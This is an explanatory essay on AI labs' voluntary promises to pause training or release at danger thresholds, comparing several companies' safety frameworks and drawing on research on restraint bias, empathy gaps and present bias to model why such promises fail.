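# Overconfidence about future restraint in AI labs' promises to pause

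## What labs have promised and how a promise to pause can fail

A pause commitment is an AI lab's stated promise to stop or delay the training or release of a model if the model reaches a named level of danger before adequate protections exist. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, have published such promises since 2023. Each company writes its own promises, which are mostly voluntary. In the basic case, a lab promises to stop later if it has to, and makes that promise at a time when stopping would require no sacrifice.

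A lab that promises to pause is also predicting that, a few years later, it will choose to wait even with a nearly finished model, rivals close behind and a great deal of money already spent. People are often poor at predicting how they will act under such pressure, and it isn't obvious that companies do better.

The promises rest on two ideas, capability thresholds and safeguards. A capability threshold describes something a model can do that would make serious harm much more likely. A safeguard is anything that keeps that ability from causing the harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from thieves, or restricting what it can do on its own. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives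 meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could engineer and synthesise a biological threat with no human involved. At High, OpenAI may keep developing the model under suitable security but may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards would be.

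A safety framework is a document in which a lab sets out its danger levels and what it will do at each. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The commitments always take an if-then form. If tests show that a model has a certain ability, then certain protections must be in place. The pause commitment applies when tests show the ability but the protections aren't ready.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. The Seoul pledge is firmer than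 what most signatories have since written for themselves. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can technically keep the pledge by setting them high.

### The seven parts of a pause commitment

A promise to pause has to specify seven things: what triggers the pause, who declares that the trigger has occurred, what stops, what allows work to resume, which exceptions apply, who may change the promise, and what happens if the lab breaks it. A weakness in any one of these can keep the promise from binding anyone, even if the rest are strict.

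The trigger is the finding that is supposed to start the pause. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement shows how hard a trigger is to define. A model crosses it by causing a full generation of progress (OpenAI's example is from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can roughly measure this, but only after several months of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much more open to dispute. Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold for automated research. It reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

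Someone then has to declare that the trigger has occurred. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, forms a "holistic" judgment and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee reviews these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At both companies, the chief executive has the most to lose from a pause and a large say in whether one is due.

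A promise to pause may cover a model's release, its use inside the company, or its training. Holding back a release loses revenue. Halting development also puts the lab behind its competitors, because it delays the next model as well. The condition for resuming matters just as much as what stops, but it often gets less care. Read literally, OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which a determined team could do without implementing them. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI requires that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so it probably intends this stricter condition to apply, although the sentence containing the word "halt" is worded more loosely.

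An exception clause lets a lab relax its promise in stated cases, usually when a rival goes ahead without protections. The usual argument is that if the danger already exists, a careful company that also goes ahead adds little to it. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

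Anthropic goes further and makes its promise explicitly depend on its rivals. It promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second condition makes this a reciprocal commitment, a promise to hold back only if rivals hold back too. Neither condition is met in the situation most people worry about, a close race against at least one careless competitor. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case anyway.

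A lab can rewrite any part of its own safety framework. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework "a living document", and both OpenAI and Anthropic use the phrase today. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's board must approve changes, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth took effect in July. Many of the changes are small, and some tighten the policy. But when a lab can revise its framework this often, a promise in it binds the lab only as long as the lab still agrees with it.

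The last part of a promise to pause is the consequence of breaking it. Both companies promise to investigate reports from staff and to take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action, but neither sets itself a penalty. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under that statute, and there it promises not to *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is too high. Its rule about halting development is in a separate document. Anthropic likewise describes its policy as voluntary and handles the statute's requirements in separate compliance documents. So the strongest language about pausing may well be outside the documents whose violation is most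 likely to lead to a fine.

### Five labs side by side

The table lists the same seven parts for five labs. It uses the current documents for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). That year, Stelling and colleagues collected quotations from all twelve published frameworks.

| Part | OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Meta (2025 wording) | xAI (2025 wording) |
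|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Ability to automate AI research, plus a condition about rivals | An early-warning "alert threshold" ahead of a critical capability level | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | Judgment that keeping a system running makes catastrophe materially more likely |
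| Who declares it | Chief executive or delegate, on advice; board may reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve if the case leans on rivals' risk | Internal governance councils | A leadership team, after internal review | The company |
| What stops | Further development | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Deployment or development *may* go on hold | Development; only a few experts keep access | The running system, temporarily; no promise about training |
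| What allows work to resume | Specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | A strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of the lead, or parity with careful rivals | Adequate mitigations | Implied only: a mitigation that works | A more targeted response |
| Exception clause | Rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards | Built into the trigger | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures | Built into the word "uniquely" | Only an unjustified rise in risk counts |
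| Amendment power | Leadership | Board, consulting the trust | The company | The company | The company |
| Consequence of a breach | Internal investigation and correction | The same, plus reports to the board and a roughly yearly outside check on procedure | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did.

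Meta's 2025 wording and OpenAI's current wording are the firmest about what stops, since both companies commit to stopping development outright. But Meta's condition for stopping is narrow. A model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe only if nothing else on the market would do, so a competitor's release can void the promise without anyone at Meta invoking an exception. Google DeepMind has the most sensible condition of the five because it is designed to trigger early, but the company qualifies its response with the word "may". xAI's promise is closer to an emergency shutdown of a product than to a pause in development.

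Four of the five columns mention rivals, so almost no lab is now promising to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Anyone who reads "we will pause" in a headline should look for the clause about competitors. Such a clause is not evidence of bad faith, because a lab that stops alone while less careful labs carry on may leave the world no safer. Anthropic gives this reason for its present policy.

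### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to quantify these differences. They turned the risk management practices of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries into 65 weighted criteria, grouped into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks on every criterion, giving 780 scores in total, and recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement with each score.

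Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, whose framework has since changed a good deal. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Four of the twelve companies shared the highest score, 50%, for their commitment to halt development, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as a pause, and left unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without that definition a lab has not really said when it will stop.

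The study assessed whether a commitment was present in a lab's document, not whether it was a good one or whether the lab acts on it, so a lab with a weak framework might stop when one with a strong framework would not. The benchmark is also demanding because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the industries behind it have had decades of practice. Inexperience is a better excuse for some gaps than for others. Measuring whether a model could help build a weapon is an unsolved scientific problem, but writing down who may order a halt, and who may overrule the order, takes no new science. The gap between the best practice (75%) and the median (20%) was widest in governance, which suggests that labs chose to leave out much of what is missing.

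### Four ways a promise fails

Suppose a lab promises to stop at a certain threshold. Two years later its model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the lab continues working. Or, as seems more likely in practice, the lab rewrites the promise shortly before the model crosses the threshold. Either failure could have quite different causes.

The lab may have misjudged its own restraint. It sincerely meant to stop, and it foresaw the rival and the impatient investors, but it underestimated how much weight it would give them when the time came. Economists who study this problem in individuals call the extra weight people give to what happens now "present bias" and their failure to expect it of themselves "naivety."

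Alternatively, the lab's incentives changed. It led the field when it made the promise, and a pause would have meant losing a few months of sales. By the time the promise fell due, three competitors had caught up, and a pause might have put it out of business. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. OpenAI's leaders made a related argument in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), which proposed shared safety standards for the industry.

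The lab may also never have meant to keep its promise. A commitment to pause pleases regulators, reassures customers and helps to recruit researchers who worry about safety, years before anyone can check whether the lab will keep it. Sincerity can vary within a company, since the team that drafted the promise may have meant it while the executives who approved it saw it as easy publicity.

Finally, the lab may have learned something that justified changing course. Thresholds are guesses about technology that does not exist yet, and some of them will be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, for example, treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made that threshold only a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that the level of ability it originally described did not require those safeguards.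 If that conclusion was right, keeping the old rule would have directed effort at the wrong danger.

Only misjudged restraint, where a lab wrongly predicts its own behavior, is overconfidence. An insincere lab made no error, because it never expected to stop. A lab that learns something new may do what it would have wanted earlier, had it known. A lab whose incentives changed did get a forecast wrong, but the forecast was about the market. The line between changed incentives and misjudged restraint is blurry, and depends on how much of the change the lab could have foreseen. Anyone could have guessed in 2023 that competition in AI would get fiercer, so a lab that promised to hold out against competition and then cited it as the reason for giving way was at least partly overconfident.

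The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A lab that overestimates its own restraint needs arrangements that take the decision out of its hands at the critical moment. Those arrangements would do little for a lab under pressure from rivals, which needs its rivals to be bound too. They would do harm if a lab had honestly learned that its threshold was in the wrong place. Insincere promises call for penalties and outside inspection.

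Outsiders can rarely tell which of the four they are looking at, because all of them end with the lab changing a document and giving reasons. Any lab would prefer to say that it changed the document because it learned something, and often that will be true. Evidence about the model, pressure from competitors and the temptation to carry on tend to arrive in the same few months, and even the people deciding may not know which of them led to the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They also pointed out that when a company publishes no log of its changes and the reasons for them, observers cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat.

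A log of lapses and policy changes helps less than one might hope. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month limit in its own policy, and that it had since extended the limit to six months so that its teams would not have to rush. The lapse was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but a gradual loosening of the policy would look the same from outside.

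OpenAI's case is ambiguous in the same way, on a larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it paused part of its training after early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 statement can support the view that OpenAI is carrying out a plan it announced in advance, or the view that it is loosening a rule that has just begun to constrain it. A better test is whether the new wording would have stopped the same training runs as the old.

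## How well people predict their own restraint

Psychologists have studied smokers, dieters and students for decades and found that people tend to overestimate their ability to resist an impulse, which they call "restraint bias". A lab that wrongly expects itself to stop is making the same mistake. In experiments, overconfident people also took fewer precautions, and so faced more temptation than they could handle. For pause commitments, this may matter more than the bad forecast itself, because a lab that is sure it will stop has little reason to write a penalty into its promise or to let somebody else order the halt.

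The subjects were all individuals and the temptations were mostly physical, so the findings carry over to companies only by analogy.

### The empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein proposed the usual explanation in 1996, which is that people who are calm, or "cold", underestimate how strongly hunger, pain, craving or arousal will affect their behavior once they are "hot". He called this an empathy gap, because people understand themselves in another state about as poorly as they understand other people. People in a hot state also misjudge what they will want once they are calm. Hungry shoppers, for example, buy more food than their household will eat. Loewenstein attributed the gap to memory. People can remember that they were very hungry, and why, but they can't recreate the feeling, so it has little effect on their plans.

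In the doctoral thesis *Thinking about feeling*, Nordgren (2007) tells the story of the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who hired porters to keep him out of opium dens. When the craving came back, he hired more porters to scare off the first ones. Coleridge had foreseen his weakness and guarded against it, but he had kept the power to undo the precaution.

The errors can be large. Nordgren cites a survey by Lynch and Bonnie (1994), who asked high school smokers whether they would still be smoking in five years. Among those who smoked less than a cigarette a day, 15% expected to be, but 43% were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be, but over 70% were. The survey can't show that being calm caused the error, since the teenagers may not have known how addictive cigarettes are. To test that, researchers have to ask the same question of people in different states.

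Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for delivery a week later, either fruit or something unhealthy such as crisps or a chocolate bar. Some employees chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people there were hungry. The snack would also arrive at one of those two times, and the employees knew which. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack in each group of 50.

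| | Would be hungry at delivery | Would be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 44% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Everyone in the left-hand column was choosing for a hungry afternoon, yet people who had just eaten were much less likely to order the chocolate bar than people who were hungry when they ordered. Those who had just eaten ordered more junk food for a hungry afternoon than for a full one, so they did allow for their future hunger, but not enough.

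A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. Of the people who had ordered fruit and were now hungry, 82% took an unhealthy snack instead. Almost nobody switched from junk food to fruit. The rate was the same among people who had been equally hungry when they ordered, though only 11 of them had ordered fruit. They could hardly have misjudged how hunger felt, because they were already hungry. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, demanding self-control of their future selves that they won't demand of themselves now. This is present bias, and it can lead people to break a promise even when they accurately predicted the temptation.

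One mildly encouraging result was that, among people who were hungry at delivery, 18% of those who had planned to eat fruit ate it, compared with about 6% of those who had not planned to. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that making a plan has some influence, although it may only be that people who like fruit tend to choose it both times. Nobody enforced the plans, and when employees felt they ought to stick to their original order, the experimenters reminded them that they could have whatever they wanted.

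Sexual arousal produces similar gaps, at least in what people say they would do. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) recruited 35 male students at Berkeley, 24 of whom answered the same questions both in a neutral state and while aroused, on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Their average answer on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history fell from 88 to 69 when they were aroused. Their average on whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no rose from 20 to 45. They averaged 92 in both states on whether a woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws, so they understood the risk just as well while aroused but gave it less weight. A lab's leaders could likewise read a worrying test result correctly and still decide to carry on.

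Twelve of the men answered three times, first calm, then aroused, then calm again, at least a day apart. Their last set of answers was indistinguishable from their first. They had apparently learned nothing about being aroused from their recent experience of it, although with twelve people a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Ariely and Loewenstein observed no behavior, and they acknowledge they can't tell which set of answers would have predicted it better. Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, came closer to checking by bringing smokers back in the state they had tried to predict. Some of the 98 smokers predicted, during a craving, how they would respond to a craving in a second session. Others made the same prediction without a craving, and they underestimated how much they would value smoking in that session. Sayette's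 explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Trouble Quitting?*, is that most smokers decide to quit when they don't want a cigarette, so they fail to appreciate how powerful the craving will be.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned these results into a formula. They argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far, so that a prediction falls somewhere between their true future tastes and their present ones:

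ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will have or do, s is their state at that time, and s′ is their state now. The function u is how much they actually value c in a given state (their utility), and ũ is their prediction of it. The number α measures the bias. It is 0 if the prediction is correct and 1 if the person assumes that their future tastes will be exactly like their present ones.

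The snack experiment gives a rough idea of how large α can be. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people whose hunger would be the same at both times showed their true preferences, which makes the right answer 78% for a hungry afternoon and 26% for a full one. People who had just eaten answered 56% for the hungry afternoon, which is 22 points too low out of a possible 52 and gives an α of about 0.42. For hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full, the same calculation gives about 0.35. This is a loose use of the formula, which describes how much one person values a thing, not how many people choose it. Still, although everyone has felt hunger thousands of times, these employees seem to have projected more than a third of their current appetite onto a day they knew would be different.

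So even people who discuss competition at length in a safety framework may have underestimated how strongly it would pull at them.

The bias also shows up where no appetite is involved. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The people without mugs, who were rewarded for accurate guesses, guessed that owners would ask $4.39. In another experiment, people who imagined owning a mug named a selling price, then asked for more once they had the mug. A lab that promises to shelve a finished model is also predicting how much it will value something it doesn't have yet.

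People misjudge losses in a similar way. Healthy people rate the quality of life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, but dialysis patients rate their own at 0.56. People adapt to bad situations more than they expect to. If the same is true of a pause, it would be easier to live with than it looks beforehand, but expecting it to be worse would make it harder to begin.

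### Confidence and exposure to temptation

In *The restraint bias*, Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) examined how misjudging self-control affects people's behavior. They ran four studies, and Nordgren's thesis describes experiments that match the first two in detail.

In one study, 72 students at the University of Amsterdam memorised strings of nine digits, either for 30 rounds, which tired them out, or for only five. They then rated how well they could control mental fatigue and estimated how much of next semester's studying they would leave until the final week. The tired students rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 and planned to leave 53% of the work, while the others rated theirs at 5.6 and planned to leave 59%. Being tired made people plan slightly more cautiously. Nobody followed the students through the semester, so we don't know whose plans were more realistic.

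The snack study did look at what people went on to do. Researchers approached people who were either entering a cafeteria hungry or leaving it full. Seventy-nine of them ranked seven snacks, took one away, and said they intended to bring it back. Anyone who returned the snack uneaten a week later would get four euros and could keep the snack, so someone with perfect self-control should take their favorite. Full people mostly took their first or second choice, while hungry people mostly took their second or third. It is hard to explain why hungry people would pick less appealing food unless they were protecting themselves from temptation. This seems to have worked, since 60% of them returned the snack, compared with 39% of the full people. That difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the researchers hadn't decided at random who would be hungry.

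The third study is the most informative of the four because the researchers changed people's confidence directly. They gave 53 student smokers a sham test of impulse control, then told some of them, chosen at random, that they had a lot of it and the others that they had little. Each smoker could then win money by watching the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking, and chose where to keep a cigarette during the film. According to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*, it could be in another room, on the desk, in their hand or unlit in their mouth, and the prize was larger for more tempting choices.

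The smokers with the flattering test result typically held the cigarette, while the others typically left it on the desk. About 33% of the confident group smoked, compared with 11% of the others, according to Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*. The test results were random, so the confident smokers had no more self-control than the rest. With about 26 people in each group, though, the difference comes to roughly six smokers. The design also can't separate the effect of the nearer cigarette from any direct effect of the flattery.

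The last study followed 55 people from a programme for quitting smoking who had gone at least three weeks without a cigarette. Those most confident of their impulse control made less effort to avoid temptation. They were more likely to spend time around smokers, to keep cigarettes nearby, and to think they could have an occasional cigarette without really relapsing. Four months later they were also more likely to have relapsed. This is the most lifelike of the four studies, but here the researchers measured confidence rather than changing it, so the relapses may have had another cause. Someone whose partner and friends all smoke, for example, will be around cigarettes however little they trust their willpower, and might relapse for that reason.

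Nordgren's thesis contains another experiment, not among the four, that more closely resembles writing a promise. He offered men €500 to take part in a fertility study that required three weeks of sexual abstinence. The study was fictitious, but the 54 men who agreed to it didn't know that. Each set his own penalty for failing, from nothing to €30. Men who had just watched an erotic film chose €7.63 on average. Men who had watched a fashion show were calmer and thought they had more self-control, and they chose €5.37, about 1% of the reward. The same calm may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic set themselves no penalty, though companies have plenty of other reasons.

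Later research fits the idea that people resist temptation largely by avoiding it. In *Beyond resistance*, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 32,049 reports from 559 people in their daily lives. People with high self-control had fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. The data are correlational, but the sample is more than twice as large as those of the four 2009 studies combined.

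*Want To Resist Temptation?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a follow-up experiment in which 49 male students in committed relationships looked at pictures of attractive women, some after watching an erotic film and others after a fashion show. A week later they repeated the exercise, but this time the experimenters told them that the women were incoming students, and so potentially available. The aroused men now looked for longer, while the calm men showed more restraint and looked for less time. If that pattern holds generally, a good record from calm periods is poor evidence of how someone will behave under pressure. A lab that has delayed a few releases while comfortably ahead has not yet faced the same pressure as a lab that is behind.

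### Predicting other people

*Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) compared what people predict about themselves with what they predict about others. The table gives three of the results, as reported in *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013). The last is from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

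| Act | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

People were far too optimistic about themselves and only a little too optimistic about everyone else. In one of the voting studies by Dunning's research group, students were also only slightly better than strangers at predicting which of them would vote. The strangers had just five pieces of information about each student's views of the election, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with what happened, compared with 0.51 for the students' own predictions. Dunning also cites a study in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did.

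His explanation is that people put their own behavior down to their intentions and other people's down to circumstances. In one experiment students considered whether they would help a research assistant pick up spilled jigsaw pieces. They thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. For other students, they expected the group to cut helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the accident, helping fell from 50% to 23%. The students had a good sense of how much a group affects people, and didn't apply it to themselves. (They were still too generous about others by more than 20 points, so a forecast from outside isn't automatically a sober one.)

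The same blind spot makes people less willing to accept help. In a study of personal budgeting, participants thought a service that monitored their spending and offered savings tips would make almost no difference to them, but would make other people 17% more likely to meet their goals. The service made people about 11% more likely to meet their goals.

Dunning advises people to predict their own behavior by asking what others would probably do in their position, or to leave the forecast to someone who knows them a little. By this reasoning, a lab's confidence that it will pause is weak evidence, even when sincere, and outsiders who know the company would make a better forecast. One could also ask a lab's executives whether they would expect a rival to keep an identically worded promise. Their answer might well predict their own behavior better than anything they say about themselves, although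 executives, unlike the students in these experiments, have commercial reasons to think badly of a rival.

Dunning is largely summarising research by his own group, which has also found that the error varies by culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from Britain and other individualist countries gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from Spain and other more collectivist countries gave away about as many as they had predicted, so the gaps found among American students may not be typical of everyone.

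### How much the evidence can bear

The four restraint bias studies had 259 participants in total, and the thesis versions of the first two include several results close to the threshold of statistical significance. Small psychology studies with results like these have often failed to replicate. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the four in 17 years, which is a reason for caution.

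A related idea, ego depletion, holds that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. It was among the best-known findings in the field for years, but *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) tested it on 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect close to zero (0.06 standard deviations). This isn't direct evidence against restraint bias, since even the fatigue study only needs the students to have felt tired, whether or not the memory task weakened their self-control. But it shows that a well-known finding may not replicate, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of the four studies.

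The evidence for the empathy gap is stronger, because different researchers have found it in hunger, thirst, pain and drug craving. The size of the effect is less certain. A later thesis, *Love on the Brain*, found that arousal affects sexual decisions, though less than Ariely and Loewenstein had reported. How far the gap extends beyond bodily states is also unclear, and this matters more for AI labs, because wanting to continue a training run is not a bodily craving. In 2007 Nordgren called the extension to other emotions "tentative" and knew of only one published study that supported it. In that study, students agreed to perform an embarrassing mime in front of their class a week later for a small payment, but far fewer were willing when the day came.

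Some of the other evidence is closer to the situation in a lab. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein and two colleagues in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, because they hadn't foreseen how curious they would become. Curiosity is probably a fair part of what a researcher feels about a half-trained model. The experiments with mugs, daffodils, ballots and jigsaw pieces don't involve a bodily drive either.

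People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a habit called the planning fallacy. According to a review in *The Psychologist*, students finishing a thesis took about three weeks longer than their "most realistic" estimate. This bears directly on pause commitments, because a lab that expects its safeguards to be ready on time doesn't expect to have to pause.

The evidence that people overrate their own good conduct therefore doesn't depend on studies of smoking and snacking, but the evidence that confidence leads people to drop their precautions mostly comes from such studies. The budgeting study is a partial exception. In an announcement from the Kellogg School of Management, Nordgren suggested that his findings raise the question of how much oversight business and political leaders need, though his subjects were mostly students.

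## How strong a commitment has to be

The men in Nordgren's abstinence experiment set themselves penalties of a few euros, but nobody learned whether that was enough to make them keep their commitment. Economists have a simple way to calculate how large a penalty needs to be, and they have run real-life trials in which savers, smokers and patients set their own. In most of these trials, more than half of the people who signed up didn't follow through.

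### Present bias and naivety

People are time-inconsistent if they prefer one course when planning and another when the moment to act arrives, without having learned anything new in between. The Amsterdam office workers who ordered fruit and then took the chocolate bar are an example. The economist Robert Strotz modelled the problem in 1955, and in 1997 David Laibson put it in a form that economists still use widely. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, uses a version that comes to this:

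U = c₀ + β · (c₁ + c₂ + …)

U is how good a plan looks today, c₀ is what the person gets today, and c₁, c₂ and so on are what they get later. The number β measures present bias. When β is 1 there is no bias, and when it is 0.5 everything that comes later counts for half as much as it would today. The same β applies to next month and next year, so it doesn't affect a choice between two future things until one of them becomes available now, which is why people can plan sensibly and still act badly.

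In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin added a person's forecast of their own future β, which they called β̂ ("beta-hat"). A sophisticated person knows their own bias, so β̂ equals β. A fully naive person expects to have no bias, so β̂ is 1. The most interesting cases are in between, where partially naive people know they have a problem but underestimate it.

People who are fully naive about their future self-control see no reason to bind themselves, and sophisticated people can work out how strong a commitment they need. Partially naive people are likely to adopt a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, but to choose one that is too weak.

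### One decision to pause

Suppose that a lab's model has just reached the trigger. Carrying on brings the lab a gain G now, such as revenue and a lead over its rivals, and a harm H later. Breaking the promise costs it a penalty P now. Carrying on is worth G − P − βH to the lab at that moment, and pausing is worth nothing, so it pauses only if

βH + P ≥ G

Suppose the harm, H, is 100 and the gain, G, is 60. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real lab. When the lab writes its promise, both the gain and the harm are in the future. Present bias shrinks them equally, so the harm is still clearly larger and the lab sincerely intends to pause. When the trigger arrives, the gain is immediate but the harm is still in the future.

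The lab partly expects this. It believes its β is 0.7 (β̂ = 0.7), so it expects to weigh the harm at 70, which is more than 60, and concludes that it needs no penalty. If its true β is 0.4, it will weigh the harm at only 40 and carry on unless the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 20.

Suppose that a rival is closing in, which raises G to 90. The lab may have foreseen this when it wrote the promise, and it sets a penalty of 20 to make up the difference between 70 and 90. But it needs a penalty of 50, because the harm will weigh only 40 when the trigger arrives. The harm and the penalty then total 60 against a gain of 90, so the lab accepts the penalty and continues.

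| Gain from carrying on (G) | Penalty the lab thinks it needs (β̂ = 0.7) | Penalty it really needs (β = 0.4) | Penalty an unbiased lab would need (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 20 | None |
| 90 | 20 | 50 | None |
| 120 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

At a gain of 120, even an unbiased lab carries on if there is no penalty. It wouldn't want to set one either, because the gain exceeds the harm at the planning stage too. This failure to pause comes from the lab's incentives, so knowing itself better wouldn't help. The lab also counts only the harm it cares about. If most of the harm would fall on other people, they may want a pause even though the lab never had a reason to, and then they have to impose the penalty.

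In the rows for 90 and 120, the lab underestimates the penalty by 30. This shortfall is (β̂ − β) × H, so it depends on the harm and on how badly the lab misjudges itself, but not on the gain. If the harm and the gain were both ten times larger, the shortfall would be 300. So a lab that promises to pause only for catastrophic risks may be making its largest mistake about those risks, provided the gain from carrying on is also very large.

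Even a weak penalty has some effect. With a penalty of 20, the lab will pause for any gain up to 60, rather than only up to 40. But the lab believes it would pause for any gain up to 90, and it may well have told the public so.

A penalty that fails to stop the lab also leaves it worse off. By the lab's own reckoning at the planning stage, it loses 10 if it carries on for a gain of 90, and the penalty raises that loss to 30. John proves a similar result for savers. In her model, people who are even slightly naive choose penalties that fail to make them keep saving, and they would have been better off without one.

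A sensible planner picks the smallest penalty that seems sufficient rather than an enormous one, because the lab might incur it in a case where breaking the promise was the right thing to do. This choice leaves no margin for being wrong about β.

It is debatable whether a company has a β. A company has no appetites, but it can behave as if it did when the executives making the decision are accountable for this year's results and someone else will have to deal with the harm. The trials below all tested individuals, and they are most useful for showing how often people who know they need a penalty get its size wrong.

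### Locked savings and smoking deposits

Commitment devices often help. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount that the client had picked. Of these, 202 (28%) accepted. The account did nothing to make clients deposit money. According to John, it raised savings by 81% on average, but half of those who opened one never made another deposit. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, six reached it within a year.

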